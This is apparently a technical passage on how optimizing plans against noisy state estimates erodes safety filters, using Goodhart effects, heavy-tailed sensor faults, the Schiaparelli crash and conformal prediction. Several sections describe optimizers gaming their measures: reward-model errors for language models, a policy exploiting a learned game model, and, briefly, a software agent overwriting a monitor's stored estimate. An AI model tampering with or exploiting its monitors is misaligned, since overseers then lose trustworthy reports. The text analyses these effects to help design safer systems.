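Now suppose that the planner maximizes speed and compares N routes past a wall. Their true margins are spread evenly between −2 and 2 metres, and a negative margin means that the route cuts through the wall's real position. Routes with lower true margins are shorter and therefore faster. The estimated margins again have normal errors with σ = 0.5 metres. The filter rejects every route whose estimated margin is below zero, and the planner takes the fastest route that remains.

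To find its true margin, pick any value g and work out how often a single random route has a true margin below g and still passes. A route with true margin t passes with probability Φ(t/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Averaging over the even spread of margins gives

q(g) = ¼ ∫ Φ(t/σ) dt from −2 to g ≈ (σ/4)·[zΦ(z) + φ(z)], with z = g/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density. The planner's choice has a true margin above g only if none of the N routes is both below g and passing, which has probability (1 − q(g))ᴺ. (This ignores the chance that every route fails the check, which is about one in a thousand for ten routes and negligible for more.) The median is the g at which this probability is one half, so it solves q(g) = 1 − 2^(−1/N).

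| Plans compared | True margin of the plan with the best estimate (mean) | True margin of the fastest passing plan (median) | Chance that the fastest passing plan is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.38 m | +0.1 m | 40% |
| 100 | 2.24 m | −0.6 m | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2.90 m | −1.1 m | almost 100% |

The sensor noise is the same in both examples. At N = 1,000, the typical chosen route runs 1.1 metres inside the wall, while its estimated margin is about 0.2 metres on the safe side. Only 5% of randomly drawn routes both pass the check and hit the wall, but the search picks one of them almost every time because they are the fastest routes available.

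If the error has a hard bound δ, no route with a true margin below −δ can pass, whatever N is. Errors spread evenly between −0.87 and 0.87 metres, for example, have the same standard deviation of 0.5 metres as before. The pass probability is then (t + δ)/2δ for margins t between −δ and δ, so q(g) = (g + δ)²/16δ, and the medians are +0.1, −0.6 and −0.8 metres. The first two are close to those for normal errors, but the decline then levels off and stops at −0.87 metres, however many routes the planner compares. A designer can cover this shortfall by demanding δ of extra room, whereas with normal errors any fixed amount of extra room eventually fails.

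The decline also depends on how closely speed follows the true margin. If speed were unrelated to the margin, the fastest passing route would be a random passing route, and about 10% of those are unsafe at any N. If the planner selected for a low *estimated* margin, it would choose routes with estimates just above zero. Their true margins would scatter around zero, and the unsafe share would approach one half but not exceed it. The true margin keeps falling only when the reward carries information about the true state that the estimate lacks. This is the case for the delivery robot rewarded for every centimetre closer to the shelf, if the reward is based on its measured true distance.

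### Correcting the estimates with Bayes' rule

In the normal example, the winner's true margin is on average 0.8 times its estimate, so the planner can remove the bias by multiplying every estimate by 0.8. This Bayesian correction replaces each estimate with the mean of the true margin given the data. Selection cannot bias the corrected estimates. Let D be all the data and let mᵢ(D) = E[Gᵢ | D] be the corrected estimate for plan i. Once D is known, any rule that chooses a plan from D picks a definite plan j, whose expected true margin given D is mⱼ(D) by definition. Averaged over all possible data, the chosen plan's true margin therefore equals its corrected estimate, whether the planner compared ten plans or a million.

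A Kalman filter already makes this correction if the noise is Gaussian and the filter uses the right variances and initial distribution. Its estimate is then the mean of the true state given everything the robot has measured, so the error still averages zero when a policy uses those measurements to select among estimates. A raw laser reading is also loosely called "unbiased", but only because repeated readings at a given distance average to that distance. Across cases with the same reading, the average true distance differs from the reading, so selecting on raw readings can introduce bias.

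If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction changes the planner's expected values but not its choice, since multiplying every estimate by 0.8 keeps them in the same order. With unequal noise, it can change the choice. With τ = 1 metre, an estimate of 2 metres from a poor sensor with σ = 1 shrinks to 1 metre, while an estimate of 1.5 metres from a good sensor with σ = 0.25 shrinks only to 1.4, so the planner should choose the second plan. Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme example, where the true value is normally distributed with variance 1 and the noise is either +10 or −10 with equal odds. A reading of 11 then almost certainly means a true value of 1, so Bayes' rule removes nearly all the noise. With two options, choosing the higher raw reading gains an average of 0.28 over a random choice, while choosing the higher corrected estimate gains 0.56.

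The correction needs the right distribution of true margins across plans and the right distribution of errors. Suppose the designer thinks that σ is 0.25 metres when it is 0.5. The correction then multiplies by 0.94 instead of 0.8. At N = 1,000, the winning plan's estimated margin is still 0.51 metres too high, compared with 0.72 without the correction, and this error grows with N just as the uncorrected one does. The distribution of true values is commonly estimated with a hierarchical model, which treats the options as draws from one population and estimates its mean and spread from the data. Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a separate article a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of that article.

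The data D must also include everything that influences the choice. In the wall example, the true margins are spread evenly, so the mean true margin given an estimate near zero is the estimate itself. Shrinkage therefore changes nothing, and the planner still ends up 1.1 metres inside the wall, because it chooses by speed as well as by the estimate and the correction does not account for speed. An estimator that also used each route's speed would calculate the true margin exactly in this idealized case. In real systems, the planner's objective is often in a separate module from the estimator, and information in the objective never reaches the correction.

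Even a perfect conditional mean is the wrong quantity for a safety check, because a route that barely passes can still be unsafe half the time. Limiting the probability of an unsafe state requires the whole distribution given the data, especially its lower tail, which is the hardest part to estimate accurately.

Demski and Garrabrant present regressional Goodhart as the easiest of the four effects to beat, since one can just use Bayes. Manheim and Garrabrant call the same effect unavoidable. Both can be right, because the name covers two different losses. The first is disappointment, the difference between the chosen plan's estimated margin and its true margin, which Bayes' rule removes. The second is the difference between the true margin of the chosen plan and that of the best plan available. Among 1,000 plans, a planner with perfect information would choose one with a true margin of 3.24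 metres, while a planner with noisy estimates chooses one with 2.90. Reprocessing the same readings can't recover the missing 0.34 metres. A planner that maximizes the margin can tolerate this loss. A safety filter benefits more from removing the disappointment, if that correction is available.

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that Bayesian estimates can usually correct the error that comes from selecting among noisy estimates. Bayesian estimates often require too much computation, and they are trustworthy only under realizability, which requires the prior to include the true state among its possibilities. An estimator that gives no probability to a sheet of glass in a robot's path will not allow for it.

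### When large errors are not rare enough

The arguments so far for choosing the best estimate relied on normal errors, which are very rarely extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove what happens when extreme errors are more common. The paper is about rewards for language models, but two of its theorems concern only an estimate M that is the sum of a true value G and an error ξ. Both assume that G and ξ are independent and that G has a finite mean.

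The theorem on heavy tails assumes that the error ξ is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. Roughly, this means that when the sum of two such errors is very large, nearly always just one of them is very large. The theorem also assumes that the tail of the true value G is lighter than the tail of ξ by more than a factor of t, the threshold. Then, as t rises, the expected true value among cases where the estimate M is at least t falls toward the overall mean of G. Extreme selection is therefore no better than no selection, because nearly every estimate above the threshold is there through error alone.

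The theorem on light tails assumes that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, goes to zero as t grows. Normal errors satisfy this condition. If G has no upper limit, its expected value among the selected cases then grows without limit. Exponentially distributed errors fall between the cases the two theorems cover. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with such errors and a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected goal levels off below 1, after which further selection doesn't change it.

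El-Mhamdi and Hoang also cover errors that follow a power law, again independent of the goal. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal first rises, then falls back to its average without selection. Along the way, the correlation between goal and metric among the selected cases turns negative. This happens because, under a power law, the higher the level an error has to exceed, the more it can be expected to exceed it by. A plan with a poor true margin needs a larger error to clear the selection threshold, so it tends to clear it by more. The plans with the best estimates are then worse, on average, than those that only just qualified.

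For a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(ρ⁻² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation between metric and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, this means selecting no more narrowly than the top 49%, or roughly the better of two plans. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, about the best of seven, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Yet in the normal example above, where the correlation is only 0.89, the best of 1,000 is still better than the best of 100. A correlation measured on ordinary test drives is therefore of little use for judging how much search is safe, unless someone also knows the tails.

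These theorems rely heavily on the error being independent of the true value, and real errors often violate that assumption. Kwa and colleagues show in a footnote that a simple dependence is enough to undo the theorems' conclusions. Let the true value be standard normal, and let the error be normal with variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. But all the highest estimates come from the middle band, because only that band has any noise, so selection can never get the true value far past 1. The footnote gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because true values at the top of the band need the smallest error to reach a high estimate. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence of this general kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall even though reward models appear to have light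 tails.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worse case, in which the error's tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse, but its mean is zero and its variance is the same at every value of the goal. Selection on the metric then drives the expected goal to minus infinity. A tester who checked the error's mean and variance at every value of the goal would not detect the problem.

Kwa and colleagues also show a result that does not require independence. If scores under a baseline policy are heavy-tailed, other policies can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the baseline. Moving a probability of about c/t onto cases that score above t raises the average by roughly c, while the resulting divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. Limiting a new policy's divergence from a tested one therefore provides no guarantee when the tails are heavy, because the new policy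 can behave like the old one on nearly every run and get its extra score from the few runs where the estimate is wildly wrong.

### Perception faults with heavy tails

Ordinary laser noise is close to normally distributed, but the errors to worry about occur when the software measures the wrong thing. A detector may miss an obstacle and return the distance to whatever is behind it, a tracker may confuse two cars and attach the speed of one to the other, or a robot in a building with identical corridors may locate itself on the wrong floor. The size of such an error depends on how far the wrong answer is from the true one, not on the sensor's precision.

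Stereo cameras can turn well-behaved noise into computed depths with a power-law tail. They compute depth as fB/s, where f is the focal length, B is the distance between the cameras and s is the measured shift of an object between the two images. If noise gives s a positive probability density p at zero, the chance of a computed depth above z is about pfB/z for large z, so doubling z only halves the chance. This tail is too heavy even for El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems, which assume a finite variance. Most stereo software discards very small shifts, which caps the error but doesn't change the tail below the cap.

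Every sensor has a maximum range, so no real error is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues suggest treating an error as heavy-tailed if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. Rare faults can do the same damage without following any particular distribution. For example, the detector used by the planner that takes the largest estimated margin might miss the obstacle 1% of the time and return 20 metres. Whenever one of the N plans has a missed obstacle, the planner chooses it, and its true margin is only average. The chosen plan's expected true margin is 1.24 metres at N = 10, peaks at about 1.4 metres near N = 20, drops to 0.82 metres at N = 100 and is practically zero at N = 1,000. Without the fault, it would keep rising with N.

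Missed obstacles also violate independence in a harmful way, because the errors are largest where the true margin is smallest, much as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case. If the background is 20 metres away, missing an obstacle at 19 metres overestimates the margin by 1 metre, and missing one at half a metre overestimates it by 19.5 metres.

For the planner that only has to pass the check, the tail of the error distribution determines how fast the true margin falls as the search grows. If routes are spread evenly over a wide enough range, the typical chosen route's depth inside the wall grows roughly like σ√(2 ln N) for normal errors and like b ln N for exponential errors with mean b. If the chance of an error above t falls as t⁻ᵃ, with a above 1, the depth grows like N^(1/(a−1)), so for a = 3 a hundredfold increase in search multiplies it by ten. Adding the 1% of missed obstacles to the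 earlier example lowers the median true margin at N = 1,000 from −1.1 to −1.7 metres, and more search brings it towards −2 metres, the margin of the worst route available. Capping the estimates limits the harm when a planner maximizes them, but it doesn't help here, because a missed obstacle passes a check at zero whether the estimate is 20 metres or 20 centimetres.

A team can look for heavy tails in its own error logs. Kwa and colleagues looked for them in the scores of two open reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 chatbot responses. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, a statistic that settles to a stable value when a tail follows a power law. Most of the results suggested light tails, and one was ambiguous. Because random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for inputs with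 unusually high scores, but found none high enough to change the conclusion. A log of perception errors is even more likely to miss the extreme tail. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 readings will probably not appear in a log of 10,000, but a planner that compares 1,000 plans at every step, each with its own reading, will encounter it about once every 100 steps.

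## Moving into states where the estimator was not calibrated

Choosing among noisy estimates can mislead a planner even if the noise is the same everywhere. Usually the noise varies, which makes the extremal effect possible. This effect has two mechanisms that need different remedies.

The estimator may be wrong in a new state because it learned from few examples like it and has to extrapolate. It may also be wrong because a sensor or a physical process starts to behave differently there. A saturated sensor, for example, has reached the top of its range and returns the same number for many different true states. A team can tell these two causes apart by collecting labelled examples in the new states and retraining. If the error shrinks as examples accumulate, the estimator had too little data. If the error persists, the readings probably don't contain the information the estimator needs,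 and the robot needs a different sensor or a rule that keeps it away from those states.

### A saturated gyroscope above Mars

The European Space Agency lost its Schiaparelli lander on 19 October 2016 after the descent took it into conditions its estimator was not calibrated for. The descent followed a fixed sequence of steps, so no optimizer was involved. The agency's inquiry, *ExoMars 2016 – Schiaparelli Anomaly Inquiry* (2017), found that the lander swung much faster than its designers' model had predicted when the parachute opened. Its gyroscope stayed at its maximum reading for about a second. The software treated that reading as the true rate of rotation and kept adding it up to estimate the lander's orientation, while the lander was actually swinging back and forth. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, which put the lander almost upside down when it was hanging from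 its parachute.

A radar then measured the distance to the ground. The software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get an altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a measured distance of 4 kilometres would become an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres. The software had no check for impossible altitudes, so it ran the steps meant for just before touchdown. It released the parachute, fired the braking thrusters for about three seconds and shut them off. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

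The saturation was brief, but the error outlasted it because orientation is a running sum of rotation rates. Ordinary flight logs would not have revealed the problem, since the gyroscope was accurate below its limit. A sweep over optimization strengths can also miss the error if it stops too early. Suppose a drone earns reward for turning fast and its gyroscope saturates at 400 degrees per second. The gap between estimated and true orientation stays near zero for every policy that turns more slowly than that. A test team that stopped the sweep at 390 would miss that a policy turning at 500 adds 100 degrees of orientation error every second.

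### How the error depends on nearby data

For a shortage of data, the gap grows more gradually. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, model a robot that learns to compute its state from camera images. The training images carry noisy labels of the true state. If n of the training states lie within distance γ of the true state x, the error satisfies

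‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lγ + σ/√n.

The bound comes from an estimator that averages the labels of similar-looking training images. Those images show states up to γ away, so averaging them introduces a bias of up to Lγ, where L depends on how smoothly the image changes with the state and how smoothly the state changes with the image. The second term is the label noise that remains after averaging n labels.

Suppose Lγ = 0.05 metres and σ = 0.5 metres. With 100 training states nearby, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.5/10 = 0.10 metres. With 4, it is at most 0.05 + 0.5/2 = 0.30 metres. With none, the second term divides by zero, so the formula gives no bound. The estimator will still output a number there, and a filter that receives only x̂ will use it.

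A wider neighbourhood helps only where data is sparse. If the training states are spread evenly over two dimensions, doubling γ quadruples n. This lowers the 0.30 metres to 0.10 + 0.5/4, or about 0.23, but raises the 0.10 metres to 0.10 + 0.5/20, or about 0.13.

We can also calculate how fast the bound loosens as a policy moves away from the data. If the density of training states follows a bell curve with 100 neighbours at its centre, a state s standard deviations from the centre has about 100·exp(−s²/2) neighbours, so the noise term is 0.05·exp(s²/4). The bound is 0.10 metres at the centre, 0.19 at two standard deviations and 0.52 at three, where only about one neighbour is left. Beyond that, there will probably be no neighbours and therefore no bound. The bound loosens much faster than the regressional shortfall grows.

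Rearranging the formula shows that if the controller can tolerate an error of ε̄ in some state, the estimator needs more than σ²/(ε̄ − Lγ)² training states nearby. This threshold is 25 for a tolerance of 0.15 metres, 100 for 0.10 and 2,500 for 0.06. Dean and colleagues therefore recommend collecting the most data where the controller tolerates the least error. For their simulated Segway, they trained the estimator on 800 images taken over a grid of positions and tilt angles. The same paper also derives how much error a filter can tolerate.

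The result underlying the bound holds with high probability at any one fixed measurement that has training data nearby, but Dean and colleagues call extending it to a whole region of states nontrivial. A planner that compares many states may well pick one where the bound fails. The bound also assumes that each image determines the state uniquely, so it does not cover saturated sensors. A thousand training examples from a gyroscope at its limit would all have the same reading but different rotation rates as labels.

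### Conformal prediction

L and σ are hard to know for a neural network. Conformal prediction needs neither, because it computes an error bound from past errors alone and treats the estimator as a black box. For the robot and the wall, it works like this:

1. Run the robot's policy N times and take one reading at a random moment in each run. The score of a run is the size of the error at that moment.
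2. Choose a miss rate ε, the share of future errors that may exceed the bound, and compute k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
3. Sort the scores and use the kth smallest as the bound. With 999 runs and a miss rate of 1%, this is the 990th.
4. In later runs, treat every distance within the bound of the estimate as possible. These distances form the uncertainty set, and the filter permits an action only if it is safe for all of them.

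Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) set out the proof in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. The proof ranks the next run's score together with the N old ones. If all N + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then the new score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks. It is therefore among the k lowest with probability k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. The proof does not depend on the shape of the error distribution, so it holds even with heavy tails, although they make the bound larger.

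The guarantee has limits even when exchangeability holds. For a 1% miss rate, k exceeds N when there are fewer than 99 runs, and the only valid bound is infinity. The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 runs, the true miss rate varies from set to set around 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The 1% is an average over states too, so if the robot spent a tenth of its calibration time near the wall, the miss rate there could be 10% with no misses anywhere else.

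A new policy breaks exchangeability. If it spends more time near the wall, where errors are larger, its scores tend to rank highest. This change in which states the system visits, caused by a change in its policy, is called a policy-induced shift. Feldman and colleagues use conformal prediction to build a warning system from cases where a person stopped a robot for acting unsafely. The guaranteed miss rate applies to future failures of the policy that the person watched.

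Installing the bound in a filter changes the policy. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example where this makes a safe system unsafe. In their example the robot's state is known exactly and the error is in the model of its motion, but the same problem arises when the state is estimated. Let x be the robot's distance to a wall, starting between 0 and 1 metre. In the model, a command u moves the robot away from the wall at speed u, but the real drive is reversed, and u moves the robot towards the wall at speed (1 + x)u. The calibration policy always commands −0.3. Under the model this is a slow approach to the wall, but the robot actually backs away, so every calibration run is safe.

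Over two seconds, the 90% bound on the model's error is 1.34 metres per second. A filter with this bound and the α of 0.5 from the speed cap requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. Near the wall this is a strong command to retreat, but with a reversed drive it sends the robot forwards. The robot reaches the wall within two-thirds of a second from any starting point. Every run also exceeds the error bound, which was supposed to hold in 90% of runs.

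### How far the miss rate can rise

Under pure selection, the damage has a simple limit. Let p(x) be the share of calibration readings taken in state x, p′(x) the share in deployment, and m(x) the chance that the error in state x exceeds the bound. Suppose deployment visits no state more than β times as often as calibration did, so p′(x) ≤ βp(x). Then

deployment miss rate = Σ p′(x)m(x) ≤ β·Σ p(x)m(x) = β × calibration miss rate.

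If deployment visits no state more than β times as often as calibration did, a 1% miss rate can rise to β% but no higher. With β = 20 the limit is 20%, and it can be reached. Suppose calibration spent 5% of its time close to the wall, with a miss rate of 20% there and no misses elsewhere, so that the overall miss rate was 1%. A policy that spends all its time close to the wall visits those states 20 times as often and misses 20% of the time. At β = 100 the limit is 100%, and β is infinite if deployment visits even one state that calibration never did.

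If a planner draws n plans from the distribution used in calibration and picks one by any rule, it picks a given plan at most n times as often as calibration did, so the optimization strength, n, can serve as β. The chance that the chosen plan misses is also at most the chance that any of the n plans misses, so the n% limit covers lucky errors as well as unfamiliar states. With 20 independent plans, the exact worst case is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

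A team that knows β can compensate by calibrating more strictly. To keep the deployed miss rate at 1% with β = 20, it needs a calibration miss rate of 0.05%, which takes at least 1,999 runs instead of 99. The calculation fails if the policy changes m(x) itself, for example, when acceleration tips the laser up.

### A shield for a taxiing aircraft

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of conformal prediction inside a safety filter. The task is to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway using a camera, with a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, standing in for the aircraft. The researchers placed the robot at random on the taxiway and recorded 5,500 images, each with the robot's true position and heading. They grouped the safe states into 15 classes by combining five ranges of distance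 from the centre line with three ranges of heading. They used 60% of the images to train a neural network to recognize the state, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.

Their filter, which they call a shield, has two parts. The first assumes perfect perception. For each state and each action (left, right or straight), it computes the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway or turn too far within five steps, if it steers as safely as possible after that action. The first part allows the action if this probability is at most λ, which they set to 30%, 20% or 10%. The second part uses conformal prediction to replace the network's single state estimate with a set of states that should contain the true one with probability 95%, 99% or 99.5%. The aircraft may take an action only if the first part allows it in every state in the set. If no action qualifies, the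 aircraft is stuck and the run ends.

The researchers then used a model checker, a program that computes probabilities over all possible runs, for runs of up to 30 steps. They compared three ways of choosing among the allowed actions:

- worst-case, which picks whatever makes the outcome under study worst;
- random, which picks each allowed action with equal probability;
- safest, which picks the action with the smallest risk in the least favourable state of the set.

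The worst-case rule is the most useful one for judging optimization. It can depend on the true state as well as the predicted set, so within this model no policy trained through the shield could do more harm than this rule does.

Larger sets made failure less likely and getting stuck more likely. The study compared the conformal shield with one that uses only the network's single answer, which can never get stuck because every individual state has at least one allowed action. The conformal shield generally failed less often. At the 95% setting it seldom got stuck and completed more runs than the comparison shield. At 99% and 99.5% it completed fewer, because it was very likely to get stuck. Part of the lower failure rate at those settings comes from runs that ended before the aircraft had time to fail. Tightening λ had a similar effect, except at the 95% setting, where it reduced failures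 with only a small increase in stuck runs. The study did not address what a stuck aircraft should do (stop, take another picture, call a person), which would have to be settled for a real aircraft before anyone could call the stuck state safe.

The model describes perception by a table of how often the network predicts each set in each true state. It therefore accounts for a policy that visits the 15 states in new proportions, but not for shifts within a state, such as a policy that keeps to the outer edge of one distance range. It also samples each step's prediction independently, whereas with a real camera, an error on a patch of taxiway will probably recur a moment later.

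Scarbro and colleagues prove a closed-loop guarantee only for perfect perception. Their theorem bounds the probability of failing within n′ steps by 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ′, provided the aircraft starts safe and never gets stuck. This bound is loose. With λ at 10%, it is 41% after five steps and 96% after 30. For imperfect perception, they would like to show that each action the conformal shield allows has a risk of at most λ with the chosen probability. The abstract describes the shield as "resulting in local safety", but they explain in the body of the paper that this would follow only if the calibration images came from the same distribution as the images the shielded aircraft sees, which in practice they don't. They suggest recalibrating on data from the shielded system and repeating, but leave both that procedure and any bound on failure over a whole run to future work.

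### Repairing the guarantee after a policy change

Others have since tried repeated recalibration. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulate vehicles that cross each other's paths. Each vehicle uses a neural network to predict where the others will go and conformal prediction to set how far to stay from the predicted positions. When one vehicle becomes more cautious, the others respond, so the old prediction errors no longer apply. The method runs the new policy, computes a new bound from the resulting prediction errors, moves the current bound part of the way towards the new one, and repeats. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also recalibrate after each update, but add an allowance for the shift that the next update will cause. They test their method on a simulated robot in a maze of 17 obstacles.

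| Test | Target miss rate | Calibrated once | Recalibrated after each update | Recalibrated, with an addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% (predictor also retrained) |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% (predictor also retrained) |
| Maze | 10% | 33.2% | 12.8% | 0.2% (allowance for the next shift) |

The shift can make a bound too large or too small. With two vehicles, the bound calibrated once was far too large, and the cautious vehicle sometimes deadlocked. It reached its goal without a collision in 90.5% of runs, compared with 96.5% and 97% with recalibration. With three vehicles, the same procedure made the bound much too small. However, a miss doesn't always cause harm. Three-vehicle runs with the 40.4% miss rate ended in a collision only 2.3% of the time, and in the maze all three methods stayed safe in every run.

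Recalibration works only if the shifts shrink toward zero. Binny and Dixit prove that the bounds converge if changing one bound by one unit changes the next by less than one unit. They do not show that their vehicles meet this condition. When they ran the version without retraining for more rounds with three vehicles, the bounds began to move again. Until the bounds settle, each new policy runs with a bound computed for the previous policy.

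The allowance in the maze experiment is meant to cover that interval. It assumes that when the bound changes from r to r′, the error in any run grows by at most κ|r′ − r|. The next bound must therefore be at least q + κ|r′ − r|, where q is the bound measured under the current policy. With r = 1.0, q = 1.2 and κ = 0.3, the smallest solution is r′ = 1.29. This formula requires κ below 1, and the proof that the bounds settle requires κ below one-third. κ comes from limits on how sharply the dynamics and the controller can change, and the general formula for it grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the allowance may be too large to use for long runs.

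*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the density ratio β directly. The method starts with a policy already known to be safe enough and a new policy optimized for reward. It caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, rescales the result, and uses data from the safe policy to find the largest β that keeps the estimated risk within a chosen limit. Simply choosing the largest β with an acceptable estimated risk would favour values whose risk was underestimated, so the method makes this choice part of the calibration. The guarantee has a small extra term that depends on how much β changes when one data point changes.

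In one test, a language model proposed strings of symbols for an artificial problem that imitates molecule design. With no limit on β, the share of invalid strings soon rose above 80%. Settings that allowed somewhat more than 60% of strings to be invalid found slightly better strings than the unlimited policy, probably because they wasted fewer trials.

This method assumes that the situations the system faces do not depend on its policy. That is plausible for a model answering unrelated questions, but a robot's action determines where it will be at the next step, so limits on single actions multiply over a sequence. If each action is at most 1.1 times as likely as before, a sequence of 50 actions can be 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. A 1% miss rate measured under the old policy then puts no useful limit on the miss rate under the new one.

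Region-wise bounds allow a much larger shift. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, predict the paths of pedestrians near a vehicle. They divide the possible situations into regions and calibrate a separate bound for each, so it no longer matters how often the new policy visits a region. The mix of situations within a region can still shift. To account for this, they assume that the error distribution in any given situation stays the same, and that the distributions for two situations in one region differ by at most L_R times the distance between the situations. A region of diameter Δ then needs L_RΔ more coverage. For a miss rate of 5% and L_RΔ = 0.02, the bound must cover 97% of the calibration errors in that region instead of 95%. If L_RΔ reaches 0.05, the region is too large to guarantee that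 miss rate.

Smaller regions need a smaller correction but contain less data. The taxiing study had 825 calibration images for 15 states, or 55 per state on average. That is enough for a separate 95% bound in each state, but a 99% bound needs 99 images per state. Wang and colleagues also assume that the vehicle observes the current state perfectly. Their theorem would need reworking for a filter that finds its region from x̂, because a wrong estimate could select the wrong region and therefore the wrong bound.

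For a robot whose errors depend only on where it is, region-wise bounds look like the best of these repairs, because they remain valid however often it visits each calibrated region. When other agents react to the robot, the errors change too, and recalibration with an allowance is safer. None of the methods can supply a bound for a region with no calibration data, but a filter can detect such a region by counting the training examples near the current reading, and halt if there are none.

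### Policies that exploit a learned model

In the examples so far, the task drew the robot by accident into states where the estimator was poorly calibrated. A policy trained inside a learned model can also learn to exploit the model's errors, much as it would a filter's false permissions. The classic demonstration is Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 runs of random play in a video game where monsters throw fireballs, and trained a neural network to predict what happens next. They then trained a policy entirely inside this network, scoring it by how many time steps it survived, and moved it to the real game.

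The policy survived an average of 2,086 steps inside the model when the network's predictions were set to be nearly deterministic, but only 193 in the real game, where random play survived 210. It moved in ways that stopped the modelled monsters from ever firing, but the real monsters still fired. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, so that the policy could not reliably exploit any particular flaw. At the best setting, the policy survived 918 steps inside the model and 1,092 in the real game. With still more randomness, these fell to 732 and 753. Survival inside the model was a poor guide to which policy to use, because the policy that survived longest there did worst in the real game.

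A planner can exploit a learned model's errors in the same way without any training. In Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle simulations, the planner searches for the best-scoring path that keeps clear of the positions a network predicts for the other vehicle. With no allowance for prediction error, 43% of the 200 test runs ended in a collision. That figure includes collisions from ordinary prediction errors as well as any from errors that the search made worse. With an error bound calibrated once on earlier runs, there were no collisions in 200 runs.

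## Actions that change the estimate or its accuracy

An action can itself cause an estimation error. The true state x determines what reaches the sensor, the sensor turns that into an observation, and software turns a series of observations into the estimate x̂. A robot's actions always affect the start of this chain, because they move the robot. The size of the gap a policy can create between h(x̂) and h(x) depends on which later parts of the chain its actions also affect.

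The three causal interventions that Manheim and Garrabrant describe act at different places on this chain. In a shared-cause intervention, the policy fixes something that drives both the true state and the estimate. Suppose a robot estimates its distance to the wall by counting the turns of its wheels. Each turn moves the robot and adds to the count. In test drives of 5 to 50 turns, the true and estimated distances rise and fall together. If an optimized policy makes exactly 40 turns from the same starting line every time, the final estimate is always the same. The true distance still varies because the wheels slip by different amounts. The errors are no larger than before, but the estimate can no longer be used to distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

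When a robot measures its distance to a wall with a laser, the reflected light is an intermediary between the true state and the estimate. If acceleration tips the robot's nose up, the light reflects off a building 12 metres away, behind the wall, so the reading no longer depends on the distance to the wall. Direct manipulation sets the estimate itself, as when a software agent overwrites the file where a monitor stores its estimate, or a robot deletes the wall from its own map.

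### A gap without noise

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal effects, unlike regressional and extremal ones, require neither uncertainty nor a mistaken model. Their example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speed to site windmills, which then slow the wind. The same can happen to a state estimate. Suppose a policy can divide its effort between an action u, which raises the true margin by k per unit, and an action a, which raises the reading by r per unit and moves nothing. The total effort is limited by u² + a² = B², and the policy maximizes the estimated margin, ku + ra. The best split puts u and a in the ratio k to r, which gives

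gap = r²B/√(k² + r²),
true margin = k²B/√(k² + r²).

These are the formulas for choosing the best of N noisy estimates, with k and r replacing the two standard deviations and B replacing the expected maximum of N draws. With k = 1 and r = 0.5, the gap is again a fifth of the estimated margin. But raising N from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gap from noise, whereas here the gap is proportional to the effort and has no built-in limit. The gap also becomes a larger share of the estimated margin once the true margin can't rise further, because any extra effort then raises only the reading, as when the robot is already in the middle of the corridor.

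If r is zero, effort creates no gap between the estimate and the true state. A sensor's maximum range also limits the gap. An estimator that receives a and knows r can subtract ra, which eliminates the gap in this example. Subtraction doesn't work for the robot with its nose up, because its laser readings contain no information about the wall. Whether that robot's estimator has a "mistaken model" depends partly on how the term is defined, since the model was right for all driving until the policy's own action made it wrong.

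### Actions that change accuracy

Many actions leave the estimate unbiased but change how accurate it is. Corva gives the example of a robot whose sensor has noise variance 1 + x², so it works best near x = 0. Before the next reading, the filter's variance for the state is 2 whatever the robot does. If the robot stays at 0, the noise variance is 1, and the reading lowers the filter's variance to 0.67 and provides 0.55 nats of information. If it moves to 2, the noise variance is 5, and the reading lowers the filter's variance only to 1.43 and provides 0.17 nats. Corva proves that no Kalman filter with noise variances fixed in advance can reproduce the beliefs of such an agent, because the right variances depend on what the agent does.

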